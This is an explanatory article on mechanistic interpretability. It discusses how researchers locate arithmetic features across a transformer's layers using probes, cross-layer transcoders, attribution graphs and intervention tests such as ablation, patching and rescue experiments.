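# Where mathematical features sit in a transformer's layers, and how interventions test it

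## What it means for a mathematical feature to sit in a layer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. Much of the work concerns language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word, a piece of a word, a number) at a time. Given the text "36+59=", a competent model continues with "95". Researchers have found internal components, called features, that respond to particular parts of that problem. One is active when the numbers to be added end in 6 and 9, another when the total is near 92. Researchers disagree about whether mathematical features sit close to the output, in one narrow region elsewhere, or throughout the network. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of people using the word "where" in different senses.

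### From tokens to an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that share a design but have different weights. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

vector after layer ℓ = vector before layer ℓ + attention output + MLP output

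The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at any depth as the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have written so far. Whatever layer 3 writes may therefore still be readable at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it, and this causes much of the confusion about where features sit.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between token positions. The model has to produce its answer at the "=" sign, so attention must move the information it needs from "36" and "59" to that position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, compresses the result back to the vector's original length, and adds it to the residual stream. Each entry in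 the longer list is a neuron.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label individually. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. For that reason, researchers use "feature" to mean any direction or unit in the activations that stands for something a person can name. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature causally affect the model's behaviour, but plenty of work that reports features does not check this.

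To find features, researchers train a dictionary, a large set of candidate features of which only a few are active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that reconstructs a vector of activations. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained CLTs of up to 30 million features on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model.

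Dictionary features do not always improve on neurons, and in arithmetic the two seem to be nearly the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined three open-source transcoders and traced most of the features that matter for addition to single neurons. Removing the contributions of these neuron-like features cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and none of the other features examined had a strong causal effect.

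An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the errors the dictionary made in reconstructing the MLPs, and the output logits (the scores of candidate next tokens). Its edges give the direct linear effect of one node on another. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for "36+59=", one path carries final digits. Features for an operand ending in 6 and an operand ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair, which feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Other paths carry rough magnitudes and lead to "the sum is near 92". The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95. The graph records what attention moved to the "=" sign but not why, an omission that matters for locating features.

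### Four kinds of mathematical feature

At least four different things go by the name of "mathematical feature", and nothing obliges them to share a depth.

Some features detect mathematical text. They respond to "36+59=" because it is a sum, and they would respond much the same way to "12+70=". Searching a dictionary for features that are active on equations will find many of these, though they may do no arithmetic.

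Other features represent an operand, either as a specific number, such as 36, or by a property, such as being in the thirties or ending in 6. These features carry information needed to compute the answer.

By contrast, a relation or partial result depends on the ingredients jointly. Examples are "one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9", "the sum ends in 5", "this column produces a carry" and, for other prompts, "greater than". When people ask where a model does its mathematics, they usually mean features of this kind.

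Finally, some features promote an answer token. Such a feature raises the score of "95", for example, however the model arrived at it. Ameisen and colleagues report that features responding to particular input tokens are common in early layers, more abstract features in the middle, and features promoting particular tokens in late layers. They observed this about features in general while labelling them by hand, so it does not establish where mathematical features sit.

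Plotting a feature's activity on every two-digit addition problem, with one operand along each axis, helps tell these kinds apart. A feature for one operand shows up as a horizontal or vertical stripe, a feature for the sum as a diagonal line, and a feature for final digits as a regular lattice of points. A feature that only recognises that the problem is addition should be active across the whole plot.

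One argument suggests that some of these features cannot share a layer. A feature's activity comes from adding up its inputs and applying a threshold. Suppose a feature took the two operands directly as input and fired for both 1+4 and 2+3. The combined inputs for those two problems are the same as the combined inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature would also have to fire for at least one of the second pair. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that no feature can go from separate operands to a general "the sum is 5" in a single step. There has to be an intermediate feature, such as the one for a pair of final digits. On this reasoning, even "36+59=" requires more than one layer, though two or three adjacent layers would be enough.

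Different features of an addition problem can become readable at different layers of a model. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given property from the activations, on the last token before the answer at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A probe for the form of the expression (a+b, b+a or a+a), trained on two-digit problems, reached nearly 100% accuracy on four-digit ones by layer 14. Carries and the value of the sum became almost perfectly readable by layer 19, and the separate digits of the result only after layer 28. The correct answer token first ranked highest somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

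So one could truthfully give 14, 19 or 28 as the layer of "the mathematics" in this model. However, the gap between 19 and 28 may reflect how the probes' classes were defined, which can change the layer at which nearly the same concept seems to appear. Yan's probe for the sum chose among ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their final digit. The final digit was therefore readable by layer 19 when the range was fixed, and became reliably readable across all three-digit sums about nine layers later.

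### Four meanings of "located in layer L"

Even when the kind of feature is settled, asking where "the sum ends in 5" sits could mean four different things.

The concept may be decodable at layer L, meaning that some readout can recover it from the activations there. The readout is often a linear probe. Another method is early decoding, which treats the unfinished residual stream as if it were final and checks which token the model would predict from it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies early decoding after every attention module and every MLP. The two methods can disagree, since a probe can recover a sum long before the sum takes the form of an answer token.

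Decodability also depends on the readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze a small case where two independent on-off features share one dimension, stored as their difference. The best linear readout recovers half of the variance of each, however rare the features are. A readout with a simple threshold approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. A linear probe can therefore fail at layer 4 even when the information is there. Conversely, once both operands have reached the "=" sign, a sufficiently powerful probe can do the addition itself, so its success is little evidence that the model has computed the sum.

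Alternatively, a dictionary feature may read at layer L, meaning that its activity is a function of the residual stream at that depth. The feature's inputs are available at that layer, but the result may not be there yet, because the feature produces it.

A feature may also sit in layer L in the sense that it writes there, adding its contribution to that layer's MLP output. An ordinary transcoder feature reads and writes in the same layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature reads from one layer but may write to many consecutive layers, which makes "the layer of the feature" ambiguous. The choice of dictionary can therefore change the apparent depth of a computation even when the model performs it in the same place.

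In the remaining, causal sense, the output depends on what happens at layer L. Establishing this requires an intervention. Ablation sets a component's activation to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt, such as "36+58=", to see whether the answer changes as predicted. Either result applies to whatever the experimenter altered, which may include more than the feature in question. If the model can no longer add after someone ablates the whole MLP of layer 6, then something in that MLP mattered, but it may or may not have been the feature "the sum ends in 5".

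Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels, and decodability belongs to the lower two. The fifth level requires that intervening on the feature change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the account predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it. They add that one level does not always imply the next. The scale has no separate level for reading and writing layers. These layers are properties of the dictionary, and they describe the model only to the extent that the dictionary computes what the model does.

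### One model, four answers

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A model with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, answers "36+59=" correctly. All measurements are taken at the "=" sign, and probes are applied to the vector entering each layer.

Attention in layer 0 copies both operands to the "=" sign, so a probe can read them there from layer 1 onwards. Nothing erases them, so they are still readable at layer 11. The sum becomes decodable at layer 7. When the experimenter ablates the MLPs one at a time, accuracy falls most for layer 6. These two findings are consistent because the MLP in layer 6 writes the sum, which is therefore first decodable from the vector that enters layer 7.

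The experimenter then trains a cross-layer transcoder and finds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The feature reads at layer 5, because the residual stream there already contains everything needed to predict layer 6's output. It writes a little at layer 6 and most strongly at layer 8. Ablating layer 8 still does little damage, because that layer mainly amplifies information already in the stream.

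| What the experimenter measures | Answer for "the sum ends in 5" | In the last third (layers 8–11)? |
|---|---|---|
| Where a linear probe can read it | Layers 7 to 11 | Mostly |
| Where the dictionary feature reads | Layer 5 | No |
| Where that feature writes most strongly | Layer 8 | Yes |
| Where ablation does the most damage | Layer 6 | No |

All of these measurements are correct, but a researcher who reported only the probe or the writing layer would place the feature in the upper layers, while one who reported only the ablation would place it in the middle.

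In trained models too, a feature can be decodable at a location without the answer depending on it there. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, and a probe decoded that quotient best at layer 2, at the token that specifies D. But when they patched what the output positions receive from that token, the answer changed only if the donor prompt had a different D. A different N or B had no effect, although either one changes the quotient, so the answer did not depend on receiving the quotient from that token. Similarly, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that three variables were decodable in transformers trained on sequences of brackets, but only one was in causal use.

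### Three rival hypotheses, and a common ruler

A localisation claim is a claim that a particular computation or concept resides in specific layers and not in the others. Its absence from the other layers is harder to support, because that requires evidence about every one of them. For mathematical features there are three candidates.

One hypothesis is that mathematical features are concentrated in the upper layers (the last third of the stack). Yan's measurements make this plausible, at least for features that promote an answer, because the result's digits and the answer token appear late in the stack. If the hypothesis also holds for features that represent relations, then interfering with those features in the last third should disrupt the arithmetic, and the lower layers should contain few of them.

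A rival hypothesis puts mathematical features in a narrow band outside the last third of the layers. Yan's probes for carries and sums improve steeply from roughly layer 14 to layer 19 of 32, which looks like such a band and ends before the last third begins at about layer 21. But Yan ran no causal test, so the probes show where the information becomes readable, but not where the model computes it.

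The remaining hypothesis is that the features are spread across the model's layers. Many layers would handle operands, partial results and answers, perhaps along several parallel routes. Ablating any single layer might then do only moderate damage. Moderate damage alone would not prove the hypothesis, because a concentrated mechanism with a backup elsewhere would produce much the same result.

These hypotheses conflict only when they concern the same kind of feature and use the same definition of location. A model could easily have operand features spread across its layers, relation features in one band of layers, and answer features in the final layers.

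Comparing models also requires a common measure of depth, and the layer number is a poor one. With layers numbered from 0, layer 12 is in the last third of an 18-layer model but in the lower half of a 32-layer one, and a 12-layer model has no layer 12. The number of layers in a range has the same problem, since three adjacent layers make up a quarter of a 12-layer model but less than a tenth of a 32-layer one.

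Some evidence suggests that relative depth, the fraction of the way up the model, describes a layer's position better than its number does. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, took two Qwen 2.5 models of different depth, 1.5B and 14B, and trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller to every layer of the larger. The maps predicted best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller. The comparison covers only one pair of models and concerns the whole residual stream, so an individual feature might not follow the pattern. Still, a layer number is much more informative when given with the total, as in "layer 19 of 32".

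## How to test a localisation claim by altering attribution-graph nodes

A probe can show that "the sum ends in 5" is readable at a given layer, but only an intervention can show that the answer depends on it there. With an attribution graph, the researcher can alter the node for that one feature instead of switching off a whole MLP, and check whether the nodes above it respond as the graph predicts. What the result means for a claim about layers depends on how the researcher built the graph and on technical choices in the intervention that aren't specific to mathematics.

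### Building the graph

The raw material is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on the model under study. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream that layer ℓ's features read at one token position, and y(ℓ) for the output of that layer's MLP. In the formulation of Ameisen and colleagues, the feature activations at layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

where the encoder E(ℓ) has one row per feature and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

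ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y, summed over layers, plus a penalty λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a), where a is a feature's activation and d is all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty works roughly like a count of active features.

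That penalty affects localisation because it is lower when one early feature accounts for a signal that several layers repeat. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features when they used ordinary transcoders. With the CLT, the path collapsed into features at layer 1. Counting nodes by layer would give quite different answers for the two graphs, although the model is the same.

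Replacing the real MLPs with the reconstructions gives a replacement model that is not very accurate. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built from the largest CLT chose the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add back the exact error that the CLT made on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how strongly each position draws on the others, and the denominators used to normalise the residual stream at their original values. These corrections are designed to make the local replacement model reproduce the original's activations and outputs exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models would respond alike to a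 change.

With those parts frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then a product of known quantities:

edge(s→t) = a_s · Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from the one where s reads to the one just below t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that converts a change in the residual stream at layer ℓ into the resulting change at t's input. It covers every route through the residual connections and the frozen attention heads, but excludes routes through other MLPs because those appear in the graph as separate nodes.

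Suppose a feature for the digit pair "6 and 9" reads at layer 5 with an activation of 2.0, and a feature for "the sum ends in 5" reads at layer 8. Per unit of activation, the digit-pair feature's output raises the sum feature's input by 0.30 through layer 5 and by 0.10 through layer 6, and lowers it by 0.05 through layer 7. These effects add up to 0.35, so the edge between the two features is 2.0 × 0.35 = 0.70. The sum feature's threshold applies to the total of all the edges into it.

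Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They replace each edge weight with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Its square contains the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of all three-step paths, and so on, so the combined strength of all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

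A node's influence is the combined strength of its paths to the output logits, weighted by the probabilities of those logits. The researcher adds nodes, starting with the most influential, until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, then does the same for edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduce *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for drawing these graphs, and use 80% for nodes and 95% for edges in their worked example. Ameisen and colleagues use about 80% and 98%.

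Pruning makes a graph easier to read, but it favours computations concentrated in a few nodes. It will keep three strong nodes but may remove most of thirty weak ones spread across the layers, even if the two groups have the same total effect. In Ameisen and colleagues' example graph for completing an acronym, the 80% threshold kept 55 nodes and a 95% threshold kept 236. Before claiming that a concept is absent from the lower layers, a researcher should look for it in the larger graph.

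The remaining step is to group nodes with similar roles into supernodes, mostly by hand. For example, in another acronym prompt, which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three features as one unit.

Grouping features into supernodes makes the graph readable and often makes interventions strong enough to have a visible effect, but it can hide the layer information that a localisation claim needs. Hanna and colleagues link to an annotated graph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Its "Texas" supernode contains six features, spread between layers 4 and 20. Altering the whole supernode tests what the Texas features do, but the experimenter has to split it by layer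 to find out at which depth they do it.

### Altering a node over a range of layers

An intervention changes the activation of a chosen feature at a chosen token position. The experimenter either multiplies the activation by a factor M, where 0 ablates the feature and −1 reverses it, or replaces the activation with the feature's value from a different prompt.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, which complicates the intervention. In the invented example above, changing only what the digit-pair feature writes at layer 5 would leave its contributions at layers 6 and 7 in place. But subtracting the feature's contribution at each layer while the model runs would count some of it twice, because the change at layer 5 would already have altered the output of the real MLP at layer 6 before the experimenter subtracted the layer 6 contribution.

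Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer in it, compute a new MLP output, y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a_s · d_s(ℓ).
3. Fix the MLP outputs in that range at these new values.
4. Let the MLPs above the range recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream, with attention patterns still frozen.

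Suppose the range is layers 5 to 7 of a 12-layer model. A feature that reads at layer 7 receives a changed input, so its computed activation changes. But the experimenter has already fixed the output of layer 7's MLP, so the change in activation never affects the residual stream. Knock-on effects appear only from layer 8 upwards.

The direct effects are also a weak test. If the graph has an edge from A to B, ablating A lowers B's input almost automatically, because the edge and the intervention use the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is the indirect effects further downstream. If B excites C, and C raises the score of "95", then ablating A should lower both C's activation and the score of "95".

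The effect of an intervention depends partly on the range of layers it covers, and this can be mistaken for evidence of where a feature sits. In the "DAG" example, from the 18-layer model, the features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through intermediate features at layer 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as they moved the end of the range up towards layer 13, and to shrink beyond it, because the intermediate features could no longer respond. A peak in such a curve reflects where the next features in the chain sit, not the location of "Analytics".

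For each supernode they suppressed in that example, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end of the range that produced the largest effect. That is reasonable when testing whether a mechanism exists. When comparing layers, though, the experimenter should fix the rule for choosing the range in advance or report the whole curve.

Constrained patching also makes it easier to get a large effect in the upper layers. If the range is layers 8 to 11 of a 12-layer model, no MLP comes after it to change the result, so the change in the logits is just the direct effect determined by the weights. If the range is layers 2 to 4, the seven MLPs above it can amplify or cancel the change. The graph's predictions also get less accurate over more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the local replacement model and the original, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about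 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. So if an upper-layer node has a stronger effect than a lower-layer one, the method may be part of the reason.

The alternative is iterative patching, which recomputes the CLT features inside the range to include the intervention's effects on them. This captures the missing knock-on effects, as far as the dictionary can represent them, but errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in their library and constrained patching an option, so "ablating a feature" may refer to different procedures in different papers.

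For the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues used a constrained intervention over layers 16 to 21. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original activation. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. They sensibly chose a range late enough for all the altered features to have an effect, so "layers 16 to 21" describes where they intervened, not where the concept is located.

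### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Features can influence an answer by changing which positions the model attends to. An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns has no edges for this influence, and an intervention that keeps the patterns frozen prevents it.

Freezing attention patterns during an ablation is likely to understate the contribution of the lower layers. In "36+59=", for example, a feature in a low layer might mark the final token of an operand, and its only effect might be to make an attention head in the next layer attend to that token. If the experimenter ablates the feature with attention patterns frozen, the head still attends to that token and the answer stays correct, so the feature looks irrelevant to addition. Features like this probably sit lower than the ones that represent the sum, because attention has to bring the operands together before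 an MLP can combine them.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover some of the missing information. Before normalisation, an attention score is a product of the vector at the position doing the attending, a fixed matrix, and the vector at the position it might attend to. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge of the graph. For a source s, a target t and a head h, the contribution is

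a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h

where v_s and v_t are the feature vectors, O_h V_h is the transformation that the head applies to what it moves, and attention_h is how strongly it attends from the target's position to the source's. To make this calculation manageable they switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. The price was that effects passing through MLPs were no longer linear.

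In one of their examples, a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The older kind of graph showed only that the model had copied "Sally" from earlier in the text. The new analysis traced the attention partly to features at the earlier "Sally" token that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed only the effect of those features on the attention scores of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts instead.

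If attention is free to respond, there is a different problem: the model can compensate for the intervention. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, another in a later layer starts to. Freezing attention prevents this but hides real effects, so it helps to run the intervention both ways, since any difference between the results must come from changes in attention. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for training CLTs and drawing graphs from them, and still lists frozen attention as one of the library's limitations.

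### Four tests of a localisation claim

One localisation claim about a 12-layer model might be that its features for properties of a sum, such as the sum's last digit and approximate size, are concentrated in the last third, layers 8 to 11. We call the nodes for these features sum nodes. The rival hypotheses are that the features sit in a narrow band at layers 4 to 6, or that they are spread over all 12 layers. Four tests help to separate these possibilities.

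- Inside ablation: ablate the sum nodes in layers 8 to 11.
- Outside ablation: ablate the sum nodes in layers 0 to 7 and let the upper layers respond. The range has to end at layer 7, since otherwise it would fix the outputs of the upper layers too.
- Keep-only test: run the model on a different problem, such as "21+47=", but give the sum nodes in layers 8 to 11 the values they have for "36+59=". If those nodes are sufficient, the model should answer 95.
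- Rescue test: repeat the outside ablation, but set the sum nodes in layers 8 to 11 back to the values they have in the unaltered run.

The keep-only test uses a different problem because ablating everything except the chosen nodes would also remove features such as "this is a maths problem", which the model needs whichever hypothesis is right. The reconstruction errors should also come from the different problem, because errors from "36+59=" could carry information about its answer into the test.

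The rescue test is necessary because a transformer computes its late features from its early ones. Removing the operands at layer 1 would ruin the addition even if all the features for the sum were in layers 8 to 11. Restricting the outside ablation to sum nodes helps, but labels are unreliable. Ameisen and colleagues admit that, judging from example texts alone, they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5 when it represented the digit pair "6 and 9". Ablating a mislabelled node like this removes input to the late nodes, so the damage does not by itself refute late localisation. If restoring the late nodes repairs the damage, the early nodes were acting through them.

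The last column of the table gives invented accuracies for one model. The unaltered model answers 96% of the problems correctly. For the keep-only test, the figure is the share of runs in which the model gives the answer that matches the inserted values.

| Test | If concentrated in layers 8–11 | If in a narrow band at layers 4–6 | If spread over the stack | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
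| Inside ablation | Large fall | Little change | Small or moderate fall | 31% |
| Outside ablation | Little change, or a fall that the rescue reverses | Large fall | Small or moderate fall | 58% |
| Keep-only test | High | Low | Low or middling | 79% |
| Rescue test | Close to 96% | Stays low | Partial recovery | 92% |

The inside ablation and the keep-only test both favour the last third. The outside ablation lowers accuracy by 38 percentage points, but the rescue brings it back to 92%, so nearly all of that damage passed through the late nodes. Without the rescue, the drop could suggest that the features are spread over the stack. If accuracy had stayed near 58% after the rescue, the early nodes would have had their own route to the answer, and the claim would have failed.

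Even so, the early nodes may represent either inputs, such as digit pairs, from which layers 8 to 11 work out the properties of the sum, or those properties themselves. In the second case, the upper layers only pass the properties on, so the answer depends on those layers even though the model works out the sum lower down. None of the four tests can distinguish the two cases. To do that, the experimenter has to plot each early node's activity over all the addition problems. A node for a digit pair produces a lattice, and a node for the sum produces diagonal lines.

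The rescue should restore only the sum nodes. Holding the entire MLP outputs of layers 8 to 11 at their original values would be easier, but it would also restore everything else those MLPs do, including promoting the answer token. Accuracy might then recover regardless of what the sum nodes were doing.

### Controls for the concept and for the layer

Ablating any large set of features may damage a model, so the experimenter needs a baseline for comparison. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, provide a careful example, though on factual recall rather than mathematics. They automatically grouped features of Gemma-2-2B by concept, then tried to make the model swap one answer for another. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing some city, they suppressed features related to the original city, state or capital and amplified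 the corresponding features for a different state. They let attention change in response.

As a control, Birardi and Paulo drew random sets with the same number of features from each layer as the labelled set, avoiding every group related to the concepts. As a second control, they took the most influential nodes in the graph, regardless of concept, until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, intervening on the labelled features produced the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the random sets and 4.2% for the influential nodes. They searched for an effective strength with all three methods, so the gap does not come from tuning only one.

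This is good evidence that the labels identify features that matter for the swap, but it doesn't show whether the layer matters, because the random features come from the same layers as the labelled ones. Suppose somebody ablated ten "sum ends in 5" nodes in layers 8 to 11 and ten random nodes from the same layers. A large difference would support the label, but it might be just as large even if layers 3 to 6 contained another ten equally important "sum ends in 5" nodes.

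To test whether the layer matters, the experimenter keeps the concept fixed and varies the depth. They compare nodes in the claimed layers with the same number of nodes for that concept in other layers, and intervene on both sets with equal strength. Matching the sets on influence as well ensures that a difference in results isn't due to one set having stronger nodes. But it may also hide a real difference between layers, because if the claimed layers contribute most to the output, their nodes may be stronger.

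If the graph has no nodes for the concept at other depths, that supports localisation, provided the dictionary describes those depths equally well. A CLT with large errors at layers 3 to 6 could miss features there, and ablating the nodes it did find would not test the missing ones.

It also helps to predict the specific wrong answer that an intervention will produce. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they didn't steer the model towards any particular answer. In an addition experiment, changing the last-digit nodes from "ends in 5" to "ends in 4" should turn 95 into 94. If the model answers 17 instead, the intervention has probably just disrupted the model's ability to add.

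Even a successful redirection at some layer does not prove that the model normally performs that computation there. Researchers had earlier located facts in language models by corrupting the subject of a sentence, restoring the original activations at one layer, and checking whether the right answer came back. Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that these layers were poor guides to where changing the weights would rewrite a fact. Birardi and Paulo have since found, similarly, that features can take part in a computation without being good targets for intervention. Their success rate was 14 to 33 percentage points higher when they altered only the features for the intermediate step and the answer than when they also altered those for the input city (or its equivalent in other domains).

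### When an ablation changes nothing

A null result is even harder to interpret, because a model can lose a component that it normally uses and still give the right answer. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) compared methods for selecting the CLT features that matter for a task. They found that substituting the value of a single feature often had no effect. On average, only 185.18 features in Gemma-2-2B and 254.54 in Llama-3.2-1B had a non-zero effect. Those were probably a small minority of the active features, since it took about 4,000 randomly selected active features to match the best 100. Chen and colleagues attribute the null results to redundant features and to compensation elsewhere in the model. Their tasks were identifying the indirect object of a sentence and completing documentation for code, so the proportions may differ for arithmetic.

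One of their examples shows what redundancy looks like. In Llama-3.2-1B, a feature at layer 0 responds to words beginning with J, and another at the same layer responds to "Jacob". Chen and colleagues measured the interaction between two features f and g as

M(f and g) − M(f) − M(g)

where M is how much of the model's performance the features recover. For this pair the interaction was about −0.375, which suggests that the two features largely duplicate each other when the name is Jacob. Removing either one alone might therefore do little harm.

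Sometimes the intervention is too weak. In the "DAG" example, reversing the single feature for "say _A" barely changed the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues often needed such negative multiples, and suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Their graphs still had predictive value. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

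The most useful response to a null result is to ablate the nodes inside and outside the claimed layers together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ablating the sum nodes in layers 8 to 11 lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, ablating those in layers 0 to 7 lowers it by 3, and ablating both sets lowers it by 70. Each set can stand in for the other, so a claim that the features are in only one of them is wrong.

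In the model from the table, ablating only the late nodes lost 65 points, and ablating only the early nodes lost 38. If ablating both sets lost 67, removing the early nodes would add only 2 points to the loss once the late ones were gone. We would expect this if the early nodes affect the output through the late ones, as the rescue test indicated.

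## Counting mathematical features layer by layer

Counting the features at each layer that respond to mathematics takes much less work than intervening on them. But how the count changes across layers depends on how the researcher selects the features, and at least as much on the dictionary they come from. A count that rises towards the output is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the hypothesis that mathematical features sit in the upper layers.

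### How to make the count

The researcher takes a dictionary of features for every layer, runs the model over a large body of text and records where each feature is active. A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "equations". Finally, the researcher plots the number of features at each layer whose labels concern mathematics.

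The labels are a weak point. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) labelled 540 features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* by giving GPT-4.1 the 40 examples that activated each one most strongly. A language model then predicted from each label whether new sentences would activate the feature. Its median accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. When it predicted that a feature would be active, it was usually right (precision 0.85), but it missed about a third of the activations (recall 0.64) because the labels describe the strongest examples and overlook the weaker ones. One feature selected as specific to Turkish also responded to verb endings in Romance languages.

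Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, has features labelled as mathematical at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, the last of its 26. Such labels therefore appear in both early and late layers, but two examples are too few to estimate the proportion of mathematical features at each layer, and both features may only detect mathematical text.

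Instead of relying on labels, the researcher can measure how selective each feature is. For each of 15 languages, Andrylie and colleagues calculated p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which a feature is active. They scaled these shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ p′_k ln p′_k

H is 0 for a feature that is active in only one language and ln 15, about 2.71, for one that is equally active in all 15. One could adapt this to mathematics by replacing the languages with kinds of text, such as equations, computer code and news.

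### Profiles for languages and years

Andrylie and colleagues applied their method to the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs, with 131,072 features per layer. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and if no other language reached half that language's rate. Of the roughly two million features, 540 passed, mostly in the middle to late layers. The two Gemma 2 models they examined showed a similar trend.

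Features shared by two to eight languages also lie mostly in the middle to late layers, but those shared by nine to fifteen are concentrated in the early to middle layers. Both groups are "features about language", so a researcher could find the peak in either half of the model, depending on which group they counted. "Mathematical" is at least as loose a category, and general detectors of mathematical text may well be distributed differently across the layers than features for properties of a sum.

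The thresholds would also exclude features for specific mathematical relations while keeping general detectors of mathematics. A feature for "the sum ends in 5", for example, is presumably active on only a small fraction of the tokens in any mathematical text, so it would fail the 10% requirement at every layer.

Features for years are closer to mathematics than features for languages are. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) drew attribution graphs for questions such as who won an award in 2024. They kept only the nodes at the year's tokens and looked for those that appeared in every graph. In Gemma 2 2B they found 31, concentrated in layers 4 to 7 of 26, with labels such as "years starting with the number 20". Features for particular years appeared from layer 4 upwards. Some of these responded to more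 than the number. For example, one at layer 7 had a label about the coronavirus pandemic, and one at layer 14 had a label about stock markets and the economy.

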